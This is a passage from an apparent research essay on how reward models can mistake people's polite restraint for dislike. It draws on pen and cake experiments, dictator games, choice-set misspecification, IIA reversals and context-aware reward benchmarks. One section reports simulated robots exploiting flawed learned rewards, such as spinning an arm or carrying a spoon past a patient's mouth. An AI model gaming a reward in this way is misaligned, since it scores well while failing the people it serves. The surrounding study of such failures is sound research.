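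*Social mindfulness in the real world* (Van Doesum, Karremans and colleagues, 2018) reports field experiments that compared people's choices with and without someone choosing after them. People at two Dutch universities were offered three pens, two in one colour and one in another. When nobody was going to choose next, 53% took one of the two matching pens. The figure was 78% when a stranger, secretly working with the researchers, was there to choose next. It was 82% when the stranger also mentioned having just had a disturbing phone call, which is not reliably different from 78%. An experimenter held out the pens in all three conditions, so the increase came from having a next chooser and not simply from being watched.

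These numbers are enough to fit a tiny reward model. Suppose its only input is whether a pen is the odd one out, and let $u$ be the extra score for that. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, the probability of taking the odd pen from a set of three is

$$P(\text{odd}) = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + 2}.$$

When nobody was choosing after them, 19 of 40 people took the odd pen, which gives $u \approx +0.59$. When an ordinary stranger was choosing next, 8 of 37 took it, which gives $u \approx -0.59$. A developer with only the first set of choices would conclude that people like odd pens, and one with only the second would conclude that people dislike them.

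The signs of the scores depend on treating the three pens as three options. If the model treats the two colours as the options, the score is −0.10 with nobody next and −1.29 with a stranger next, so people choosing with nobody next look almost indifferent. Either way, the stranger's presence lowers the score by about 1.19, so the experiment measures the effect of the situation more reliably than it measures the underlying taste.

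In a second experiment, Van Doesum and colleagues approached people leaving a lift and told some of them that one more, unspecified person would take part. Of these participants, 60% took a common pen. When the interviewer instead pointed out a particular woman who would choose next, 76% did. Data that recorded only whether somebody was waiting would not capture this difference. The researchers could not tell whether seeing the woman made people more aware of her, more willing to be kind or more worried about her opinion.

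It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and read taste as restraint. Engel and Van Lange (2021), in *Social mindfulness is normative when costs are low*, cite a 2018 experiment by Mischkowski and colleagues in which 63% of participants took one of two red apples and left the single green one. Subtracting the people who would have preferred red anyway left 36%. So more than two in five of the people who looked considerate were taking the apple they liked. A developer who corrected every such choice for politeness would wrongly conclude that those people preferred the green apple.

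### What restraint costs

Someone who leaves the green apple for another person and takes a red one gives up little, because the two are about equally good. Engel and Van Lange tested the same courtesy in a game where it could reduce the first player's earnings. If the first player left the second player a choice, the first player earned 6 tokens and the second could earn 6 as well. If the first player took the choice away, the second player got 3 tokens and the first earned between 5 and 12, depending on the round.

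When taking the choice away brought no extra profit, 28 of 30 first players left it open. When it brought one extra token, 14 did, and at two extra tokens, 9 did. At four or more, about 13% did. Part of this drop may have come from a dislike of giving up a lead, so the researchers ran another version in which the first player always stayed ahead. The share who left the choice open still fell from 83% with no extra profit to 41% at one extra token, then declined more slowly to about 21% at six.

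This supports Bhattacharyya and colleagues' objection to treating a norm as an outright ban. It also suggests that a reward model is most likely to misread refusals when the person likes the option only mildly, since people who badly want the last slice will often take it. However, money may exaggerate the drop, because a visible profit can make people see the choice as a business decision rather than a matter of manners.

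Economists have found a similar sensitivity in the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to share money with another who has no say. In the usual version, the dictator can only give or keep. Engel and Van Lange note that most dictators keep most of the money but many give some away, which economists have often taken as a sign that people care about what others receive. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) and *Dictator Game Giving* (Bardsley, 2008) added an option to take some of the other person's money. Dictators became much less generous, although they could still give as before.

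Keeping everything is the greediest option in the usual dictator game, where dictators can give but not take, but it looks moderate once taking is allowed. Dictators who give a little in the usual game but neither give nor take when they could do both resemble the cake chooser, who avoids the largest slice on the plate whatever its size. This pattern also violates contraction consistency, because removing the option to take makes people stop choosing to keep everything, even though they still can. A reward model trained only on the usual game would give generosity a fixed value and overestimate how much people give when they can also take.

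Bardsley considers two explanations for why people give less when an extra option is added. The value of an option may depend on what else is on the menu, as with restraint. Or giving may be partly an artefact of the experiment, because people who are handed money and asked how much to give infer that the researchers expect them to give. In that case, people learn something about the situation from the extra option, much as the diner does from the snails and frog's legs on Luce and Raiffa's menu. Both explanations predict the same drop in giving, so the drop alone does not show which is right.

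### Do onlookers allow for manners?

An observer should learn less about a person's taste from a choice made when other people are present. Suppose someone is equally likely to prefer red or green apples and, when nobody is next in line, takes the preferred colour 90% of the time. If this person takes a red apple, the observer should be 90% sure that they prefer red. Now suppose someone is next in line and there is only one green apple. People who prefer red still take red 90% of the time, but people who prefer green politely take red 60% of the time. If the person takes red in this case, the observer should be only 60% sure that they prefer it, since $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$.

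Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, built a model of how people reason in such cases. It assumes that onlookers see a chooser $A$ as weighing two things, $A$'s own reward from a decision $d$ and the reward that $A$ expects the next person, $B$, to get from what is left:

$$U(d) = w_A R_A(d) + w_B\, \mathbb{E}[R_B(d)].$$

The onlooker infers the weights from the choice. A chooser who gives up a favourite snack that $B$ also likes must have a fairly large $w_B$. In three experiments, Davis and colleagues told participants what $A$ liked and what $A$ believed about $B$'s tastes, showed them $A$'s choice and asked how much $A$ cared about $B$. The model predicted their answers well, unlike simpler models that left out what $A$ knew about $B$.

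In another experiment, the participants knew how much $A$ cared about $B$ and had to work out what $A$ knew about $B$'s tastes. The model again matched their answers. So people can treat a choice as the combined result of taste, concern and knowledge. But in all these experiments the participants were told $A$'s taste, so none of them had to decide how much a considerate choice reveals about that taste.

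Studies with children are more relevant, though they measure how participants judge restraint rather than what tastes they infer from it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, in *Leaving a Choice for Others*, found that by the age of six, American and Chinese children think better of a character who leaves others a choice of snacks, but only if the character could have done otherwise. Li, Zang and Zhao, in *Satisfying personal preference or being considerate?*, varied what they told Chinese children and adults about the character's taste. If the character preferred the unique item, or if participants knew nothing about the character's taste, older participants found leaving a choice nicer than younger ones did. If the character preferred the identical items, neither children nor adults thought better of the character for leaving a choice.

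People therefore recognize that someone who seems considerate may just be choosing what they like. To be consistent, they should also recognize that an apparent preference may be consideration, but these experiments do not test whether they do. Some indirect evidence suggests that they often don't. Yamagishi and colleagues mention a Japanese study from 2000 in which most participants said their own values were individualistic but believed that other Japanese people held collectivist ones. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own restraint but mistake other people's restraint for conviction. Kim and Markus, trained observers, also inferred a preference from choices that many people would have reversed in another situation.

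This matters for language models because much of what they could learn about manners comes from people describing one another. A model can learn to allow for politeness if writers routinely do so, but it can also learn to mistake restraint for dislike if they routinely write that a guest who left the cake doesn't care for cake.

### The same options in a different situation

An experiment on art and trivia shows most clearly how researchers can separate taste from social influence. In *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) had 174 German students choose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to factual questions. The students made their first 50 choices in each task without knowing what anyone else had chosen. Before each of the last 10, they saw what five others had picked.

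To avoid asking the same question twice, which might tempt people to repeat themselves, the researchers estimated each taste indirectly. If they wanted to know how strongly a student preferred painting B to painting A, they used the student's earlier comparisons of A and B with two other paintings, C and D. This works as long as a student's tastes are roughly consistent from one pair to the next. They then fitted the model

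$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_j}\, s_j^{\,f}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda v_k}\, s_k^{\,f}},$$

where $v_j$ is the student's own taste for option $j$ and $s_j$ is the share of other people the student expects to choose it. This is the Boltzmann formula with an extra term for other people. The number $\lambda$ measures the pull of taste and $f$ measures the pull of the crowd, with $f = 0$ for someone who ignores it. Because the researchers measured taste before the crowd came in, the data could determine both numbers.

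Both taste and the crowd mattered, since removing either from the model made its predictions of students' choices worse. The average $f$ was about 1.2 for paintings and 2.6 for factual questions, where other people's answers may be informative. In sessions where an outside evaluator saw the choices and picked one student to lose 10 euros, students followed the crowd more closely on paintings. They followed it less when the evaluator picked someone to gain 10 euros. Choosing the popular painting leaves nobody else worse off, so this is conformity rather than restraint. But the effect of expected punishment agrees with Yamagishi's idea that people play it safe when standing out could hurt them.

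The pen experiments all keep the pens the same and change who is watching, who chooses next, or whether anyone chooses next at all. A fixed liking for a colour, or for odd pens, would produce the same choices each time, so any reliable change must come from the situation. The dictator games are a partial exception because they add options to the menu, but the ways of giving that people abandon remain on it. These designs supply the equivalent of the choices outside the party in the cake example. Without such choices, the data could determine only the sum $w + v$.

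A choice made alone reveals a person's taste only if they stop being polite when no one is watching. Some of the students in Yamagishi's private booths may have left the pen whose color differed from the rest out of habit.

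## What simulated learners do when they misjudge the choice

An observer who wrongly excludes some of a person's options, or includes options the person never really had, will misread the person's tastes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

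The robot's mistake is about the menu, which Freedman and colleagues call the choice set. Let $C_H$ be the menu the human really chose from and $C_R$ the menu the robot assumes. The robot sees the choice $c$ and updates its beliefs about the reward weights $\theta$ with the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(\theta \mid c) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C_R} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}\; P(\theta).$$

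Every other option in $C_R$ counts as one the human rejected, even if the human never considered it. Freedman and colleagues call this error *choice set misspecification*.

### Five ways to get the menu wrong

If the human picks an option outside the set the robot assumed was available, the robot can detect that the assumed set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues set those cases aside. They sort the rest by whether the best option was open to the human and by how the actual and assumed sets overlap, then simulate each class.

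| Class | Was the best option open to the human? | How the assumed menu differs from the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.040 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds false options | −0.040 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds false options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The simulations use four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A route starts in the upper left corner, can last up to 35 steps, and earns a reward for reaching the goal in the lower right. The robot knows what the goal is worth but has to infer how the human values lava and each extra step. A simulated human demonstrates the best route on its menu. The robot infers the human's values twice, once using the real menu and once using the assumed one, and plans a route from each result. *Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong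 menu, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

Freedman and colleagues ran 24 randomly generated cases per class. The median regret was zero in every class, so the typical mistake lost the robot no reward. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. Because the researchers wrote the true reward, they could measure these losses exactly, which nobody can do with real people. But they drew the menus at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the averages do not show how much harm such mistakes do outside the grid.

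Freedman and colleagues also prove that assuming the wrong menu does no harm on average if the human would make the same choice from either menu and each pairing of real and assumed menus is as likely as its reverse. Suppose the robot loses 3 units by assuming menu X when the real menu is Y. If the menus are swapped, the human makes the same choice, so the conclusions the robot would draw from the real and assumed menus also swap, and the mistake now gains it 3 units. The gains and losses cancel, which is why A1 and A2 have equal and opposite averages.

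The robot makes its worst inference when the human's choice is the worst option on the assumed menu. In one example, the human can choose only between two bad routes and takes the longer one because it crosses slightly less lava. If the robot assumes the menu also includes some shorter routes (class B2), it correctly infers that lava is bad but wrongly infers that long routes are good. If it assumes the menu contains the chosen route and otherwise only shorter routes with less lava (class B3), it infers that the human likes both lava and long routes, when the human dislikes both.

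In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random menus with a plausible human bias. People tend to think of a goal as the place to stop, so the simulated human considers only routes that end there. The robot also considers a route that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere. The human never thinks of this better route and demonstrates a long one through lava. The robot's regret is 0.666, about three times the average for B2, the class this case belongs to. The entropy change is −0.614, which means the robot is also less certain than it would have been with the correct menu.

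### An option in plain sight

The polite cake chooser rules out the largest slice, so the real menu is the other slices, but a standard learner assumes the menu is the whole plate. This puts restraint in class B2, where the simulated losses were moderate on average. Freedman and colleagues argue that B2 avoids the complete reversal seen in B3 because the assumed menu includes everything the human could have chosen, and therefore includes something worse than the choice as long as the human had more than one option.

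When a plate holds two slices, the polite chooser can only take the smaller one. The learner assumes both were available and, as in B3, infers the opposite of the chooser's real preference. A human with a single option may be unusual in a gridworld, but the case matters for reward models because they learn mostly from pairs. When there are more slices, the chooser also passes over smaller ones, which keeps the learner from reversing the preference completely.

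The theorem about harmless mistakes doesn't help either, because restraint breaks both its conditions. The chooser would take a different slice if the largest were open, and the learner's mistakes all go in one direction, because it treats closed options as open and never the reverse.

Repetition makes this worse, because a reward model learns from many choices, while the gridworld robot learns from one demonstration at a time. Suppose a learner starts with equal belief in $w = 1$ (a liking for large slices) and $w = -1$ (a dislike), with $\beta = 1$. Each time the chooser takes the smaller of two slices that differ by one unit, the odds of dislike grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. The learner gives dislike a probability of 73% after one polite choice and over 99% after five.

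Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large menu, because this makes B3 less likely. In the restraint case, assuming too large a menu is what causes the mistake, but adding worse options can make the resulting error smaller. If the learner counts taking no cake as a slice of size 0, then someone who takes size 1 from a two-slice plate has chosen the middle option from {0, 1, 2}. The fitted weight on size is then zero, as with the plate of three, which is still wrong but better than a negative weight.

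The cake chooser is only partly like the peanut shopper. Pointing out the cheap packet may change what the shopper buys, but the cake chooser has already seen the large slice and will still leave it. The slice becomes available when the other guests go home, although nothing on the plate has changed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' objection to outright bans also applies to treating the slice as unavailable, since people sometimes break the norm.

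Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, handles overlooked differences more gradually. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three. Restraint would act like a default that favours the modest option. If this default grows in proportion to size, a reward model can fit the choices exactly, and its scores will combine the liking for cake with the manners.

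Xing also describes a test that can reveal some of these problems even in choices between two options. Suppose the chooser takes size 1 over size 2 in 80% of cases, and size 2 over size 3 equally often. Each choice has odds of 4 to 1, so any fixed scores that fit both must predict size 1 over size 3 at 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the chooser takes size 1 only 80% of the time in that pair too, no fixed scores fit all three results. Xing found such inconsistencies, larger than chance would explain, in people's votes on pairs of language models in Chatbot Arena. Either uneven attention or politeness could produce them, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

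### Too many versions of the same answer

A learner can also go wrong by treating near-copies as distinct options. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) considers three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at one half. But a Boltzmann model that scores all three messages equally gives each one third, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

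This error can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another, and every menu has two messages of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The majority splits its choices, so the popular messages get 30% each and the unpopular one gets 40%. To match these shares, the reward model has to score the unpopular kind $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$ higher. An assistant trained to maximise the score will produce what most people like less. If every menu had one message of each kind, the model would have learned the correct order from the same people.

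Xu and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, and it gets worse when the assistant already produces mostly popular messages. In their analysis, the unpopular kind scores higher if the popular kind's share of the choices is smaller than its average share of the places on menus that contain both kinds. Suppose the assistant writes menus of four messages, and 80% of its messages are of the popular kind. The popular kind then fills about 66% of the places on menus that contain both kinds, so the unpopular kind still scores higher when people choose the popular kind 60% of the time.

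Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small language model trained as a reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training menu had one answer from each source, the reward model correctly scored the GPT-4 answers higher. When each menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%.

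Pairs prevent the problem with the usual method, and Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert longer menus into pairs. But pairs don't prevent it with every method. One exception is inclusive learning, which trains an assistant to reflect the range of tastes in a population. In the 60/40 case, with 10 possible messages of the popular kind and 100 of the unpopular kind, the fitted assistant produces the popular kind only about 13% of the time.

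Restraint violates the same assumption for a different reason. Each pet lover has a fixed taste, and the problem is that their votes split among synonyms, whereas the cake chooser's own ranking changes with what is on the plate. Duplicates also have opposite effects in the two cases. Adding "feline" takes choices away from "cat", but adding a second mango to the basket makes the mango-lover willing to take one. Programming the reward model to treat "cat" and "feline" as the same option would fix the first problem but not the second. Collecting comparisons in pairs prevents Xu and colleagues' reversal but produces the clearest misreading of restraint.

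### High accuracy on new comparisons, bad behaviour afterwards

A learner may know exactly which options were available and still attribute the choice to the wrong feature. Researchers call this *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that merely occurred alongside the real cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so agents could mistake the goal for running right instead of getting the coin.

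Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. They used a known true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements and fitted a neural network to the labels. Then they trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

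| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not the later training. In the feeding task, almost every example showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot could raise its score by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The party-trained reward that favours ever smaller slices makes a similar error, because it extends a trend in the training data far beyond the range of that data.

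Tien and colleagues also tested *distractor features*, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. One distractor in the reaching task was the speed of the arm's joints, but faster movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the examples. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors, and removing all of them improved it greatly. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

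Hiding relevant information also ruined the learned reward. When the reward model's input left out information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted input succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information harmed reward learning rather than the robot's ability to feed someone. A reward model has a similar handicap if its input doesn't show whether others are waiting for cake.

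The scratching task suggests that access to the whole menu may not be enough either. The network had all the measurements it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, yet it learned a useful reward only after the researchers added a ready-made "scratched" feature. A model would also have to combine several inputs to work out which slice is the largest on the plate, so even a model given every slice might still learn a simple penalty on size.

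The simulated annotators in these experiments never chose an option out of politeness. Tien and colleagues did vary the labels, for instance by flipping 10% of them at random or by giving more weight to the end of a movement than to its beginning. Such changes could leave test accuracy high while the robot's behaviour got much worse. But the labels still came from the true reward, so more varied examples could in principle expose a misleading feature, whereas seeing more guests politely take two slices at parties could not.

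### Simulated people who consider others

Recent tests of learned rewards in new settings still mostly simulate people as noisy rather than polite. *MAVRL* (2026), which combines several types of feedback, tests learners that underestimate the noise in people's comparisons or misjudge how readily people stop a robot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects feedback from several environments to narrow down the possible rewards, but models the person with the same Boltzmann formula as Freedman and colleagues.

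The simulated users in *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) do respond to context. A robot's distance from a stove matters to them when the stove is hot, and the tilt of a cup matters more when the cup is full. The learner asks users how the context affects each feature, then uses the answers to learn several different rewards. It needed about a tenth as many preference comparisons as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. This is good evidence that a learner can separate a lasting preference from a passing circumstance. But the circumstances were heat, weight, fullness and sharpness, which change how much a feature matters, whereas company makes the cake chooser take the smaller of two slices instead of the larger.

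Research on safety constraints deals with people who give up something they want because a rule forbids it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a learner can represent such a rule as a penalty in the reward, but argues that modelling safety explicitly is essential for the reward to transfer efficiently to new tasks. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and finds a trade-off between simplicity and transfer to new environments. The negative weight on cake size is a simple penalty of this sort, and it is adequate only for the parties it was learned from.

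Other simulated learners, such as the agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), assume that others follow shared norms and infer those norms from what the others do. People seem to reason partly in this way. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* compared several models with participants' judgments. For littering, a model that explained actions by desires alone had a correlation of 0.77 with people's answers, compared with 0.93 for the model in which norms affect both desires and actions. For returning a tray, both correlations were 0.94. Leaving out norms therefore reduced the fit more when the norm was a prohibition, like the norm against taking the last slice.

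The closest thing to a simulated polite chooser appears in Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents care about their own reward and, to a degree $\lambda$, about everyone else's. With two people, agent $i$ maximises

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i r_j.$$

Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula can reproduce the cake chooser's rule, although they did not simulate that example. Suppose the reward is the size of the slice a person gets, and the next person will take the largest one left. From {1, 2, 3}, taking size 3 is worth $3 + 2\lambda$, taking size 2 is worth $2 + 3\lambda$ and taking size 1 is worth $1 + 3\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the agent takes size 2. From {2, 3, 3}, it takes a 3 because another 3 remains. When alone, it takes the largest slice.

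As with the pens, observing choices in different company helps to reveal what someone wants for themselves. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can separate an agent's own reward from its altruism by watching each agent in two groups that differ enough. In their random games, the altruism level $\lambda$ ranged from −5 to 5, so some agents put others well ahead of themselves. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 using data from several groups and 0.352 using data from only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

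The researchers also tested what happens when an assistant acts on a confused estimate. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, and the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner with adjustable altruism. Making the AI more altruistic reliably helped the other chef when the estimates came from all three pairings. It did not help, and sometimes did harm, under a competing method that used data from only one pairing, because the AI was generous with things the other chef did not want.

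These agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic in every situation, so they do not follow manners that apply at a party but not at home. None of these simulations trains a reward model on a polite chooser's comparisons and then gives it a new menu, although the cake chooser's rule would take only a few lines of code to write.

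## Whether language-model reward models take the situation into account

Most of the simulated learners received only a few numbers describing each option. A reward model built on a language model receives far more information, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the misreading matters today. If a user mentions that six colleagues are waiting for cake, that fact is in the prompt, and the underlying network was trained on plenty of text about manners. The reward model could score a large slice low at the office and high at home, but training won't necessarily teach it to.

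### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

In most preference datasets, each pair of responses appears under only one prompt. A reward model lowers its training loss by widening the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and it can often do that from the responses alone. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, by keeping each pair of responses but replacing the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values rather than shrinking, even though neither response was written for the new prompt. This happened in both datasets they tried, which had been part of the model's training data.

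Mao and colleagues therefore split the reward into a prompt-dependent part $r_1$ and a response-only part $r_2$:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y).$$

Only gaps between responses affect the predicted choice, so they work with gaps, written $\Delta r$. The response-only gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the number $\Delta r_2$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

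where the average runs over the prompts that could have led to these two responses. Once this number is subtracted, what remains favours neither response until one knows the prompt. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a simple search finds the answer without training a second model.

A model can take the situation into account and still have a large response-only part. Suppose a model scores "take the large slice" 2 points above "take the small slice" when the user is alone, and 2 points below it when others are waiting. If half the prompts mention others, $\Delta r_2$ is 0. If 90% of them do, it is about −1.79, which looks like a strong dislike of large slices even though the model handles both situations correctly. Like the weight fitted to mixed company, this number partly reflects how often others were present. Swapping the prompt tests more directly whether the model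 takes the situation into account.

Mao and colleagues also ran a training experiment that resembles observing cake choices both at home and at parties. They took comparisons from SHP, an open preference dataset, and added copies with the label reversed and an extra sentence in the prompt. This sentence was a request for an answer as short as possible if people had preferred the longer response, and as long as possible otherwise. The two responses stayed the same, and the new prompt fully accounted for the reversed preference.

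A reward model with a billion weights, trained on this mixture in the usual way, mostly failed to learn the distinction. Its response-only part came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. On RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, the model averaged 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for one trained only on the original comparisons. A version that postponed training on pairs with a large response-only gap reached 51.6%.

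In the cake example, choices from both situations are enough to determine both weights, but this experiment shows that a network can miss the distinction even when the data contain it. The model was small, and length is an unusually easy cue. However, the same postponement raised average RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% with 8-billion-parameter models and 300,000 ordinary comparisons, so the problem does not seem confined to small models or artificial data.

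Newer results show that scores do depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rescored responses after replacing their prompts with one fixed instruction. With the real prompts, the models' average scores for each prompt's responses correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

This is evidence that the models use the prompt to judge how good a set of answers is overall. To avoid the misreading in the cake example, though, a model has to use the prompt to change the gap between the responses' scores. Otherwise, it could mark down every slice at a party and still rank the smallest slice first at home.

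Some models do show such changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, another open reward model, with prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A response scored slightly higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender on the model's own scale. The model's scores therefore depend on who is in the conversation, but not always appropriately, since identical responses scored systematically higher under the white and male prompts. Christian and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, likewise found that ten open reward models were sensitive to how a prompt was framed, in ways that mirror human biases.

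### When the situation reverses the right answer

A stricter test gives the model two responses and two situations, with a different response better in each situation. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built more than 20,000 such examples for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They start from Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are meant to hold in all circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many questions put to raters, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments but don't specify the circumstances.

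One of the prompts is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response focuses on nutrition and history, and the other on the economics of the pizza business. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition. The added context either states the criterion outright, such as including nutritional facts, or only describes the student's situation. Without any context, every model scored about 50%, as the design guarantees.

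| Judge | Accuracy with the criterion stated | Accuracy with the situation described |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Reward model trained on such reversals (7B) | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 examples) | 97% | 95% |

Models without the special training were 10 to 15 points less accurate when they had to work out from the situation what mattered. Reward models usually have to work out that politeness matters, because a user is more likely to mention that colleagues are in the kitchen than to ask for a response that respects the colleagues' claim to the largest slice.

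Models also sometimes disregarded explicit instructions. Pitis and colleagues told them that the task was to find bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed these instructions would mostly disagree with ordinary human votes. UltraRM still agreed with 72% of votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 77% without the instructions, while GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39%. A tendency to score good answers highly is hard to override, and a tendency to score large slices low might be too, though the experiment didn't test that.

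Pitis and colleagues also separate two ways in which a score can go wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses and $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate. If the real context is $c$ and the model assumes $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The term $|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|$ is the error the model would make even if given the correct context. For example, given that colleagues are waiting, it may still be wrong about what politeness requires of the user. The term $|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$ is the error from using the wrong context, such as treating a user who is alone as if they were at a party.

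A reward model is most likely to assume the wrong context when the prompt gives none, because it must then fall back on a default. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label examples according to five invented user profiles. Without a profile, their specially trained reward model agreed with one of these users only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When given a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of that user's choices, it agreed 76% of the time. Similarly, a model trained mostly on choices made at parties might assume that the user was with other people unless told they were alone.

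More recent reward models do better than chance but still make many errors. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 tasks, each with four responses and prompts tailored to make each response the best in turn. In a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70% at ranking pairs of responses and 49% at picking the right response from all four.

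A model that ignored the prompt would rank the two responses in a pair the same way under both prompts, so it would be right under one and wrong under the other. It would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. The best model's accuracy of 70% means that it correctly reversed its ranking for between 40% and 70% of pairs. *EVALUESTEER*, a 2025 benchmark, similarly reports a 12.11% gain in accuracy when reward models receive a description of the user's values or preferred style.

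Reward models therefore take the situation into account, but not reliably. These tests vary the reader's expertise, purpose, values or taste in style, but not whether somebody else wants the cake.

### Kindness and candour in language models

A reward model that allows for manners would have to separate what people think from what they say or do out of consideration. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how language models balance honesty and consideration, using a model of human politeness that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020. In one test question, somebody has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The question gives the expert's true opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the language model picks which of eight phrases the expert would say.

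The politeness model assumes that a speaker weighs three goals when choosing an utterance $u$:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The informational goal $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. The social goal $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the average rating the listener will believe the cake received, so it is higher for flattering remarks. The presentational goal $U_{\text{pre}}$ is high when the listener is likely to think the speaker has a particular balance of candour and kindness, $\phi$, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

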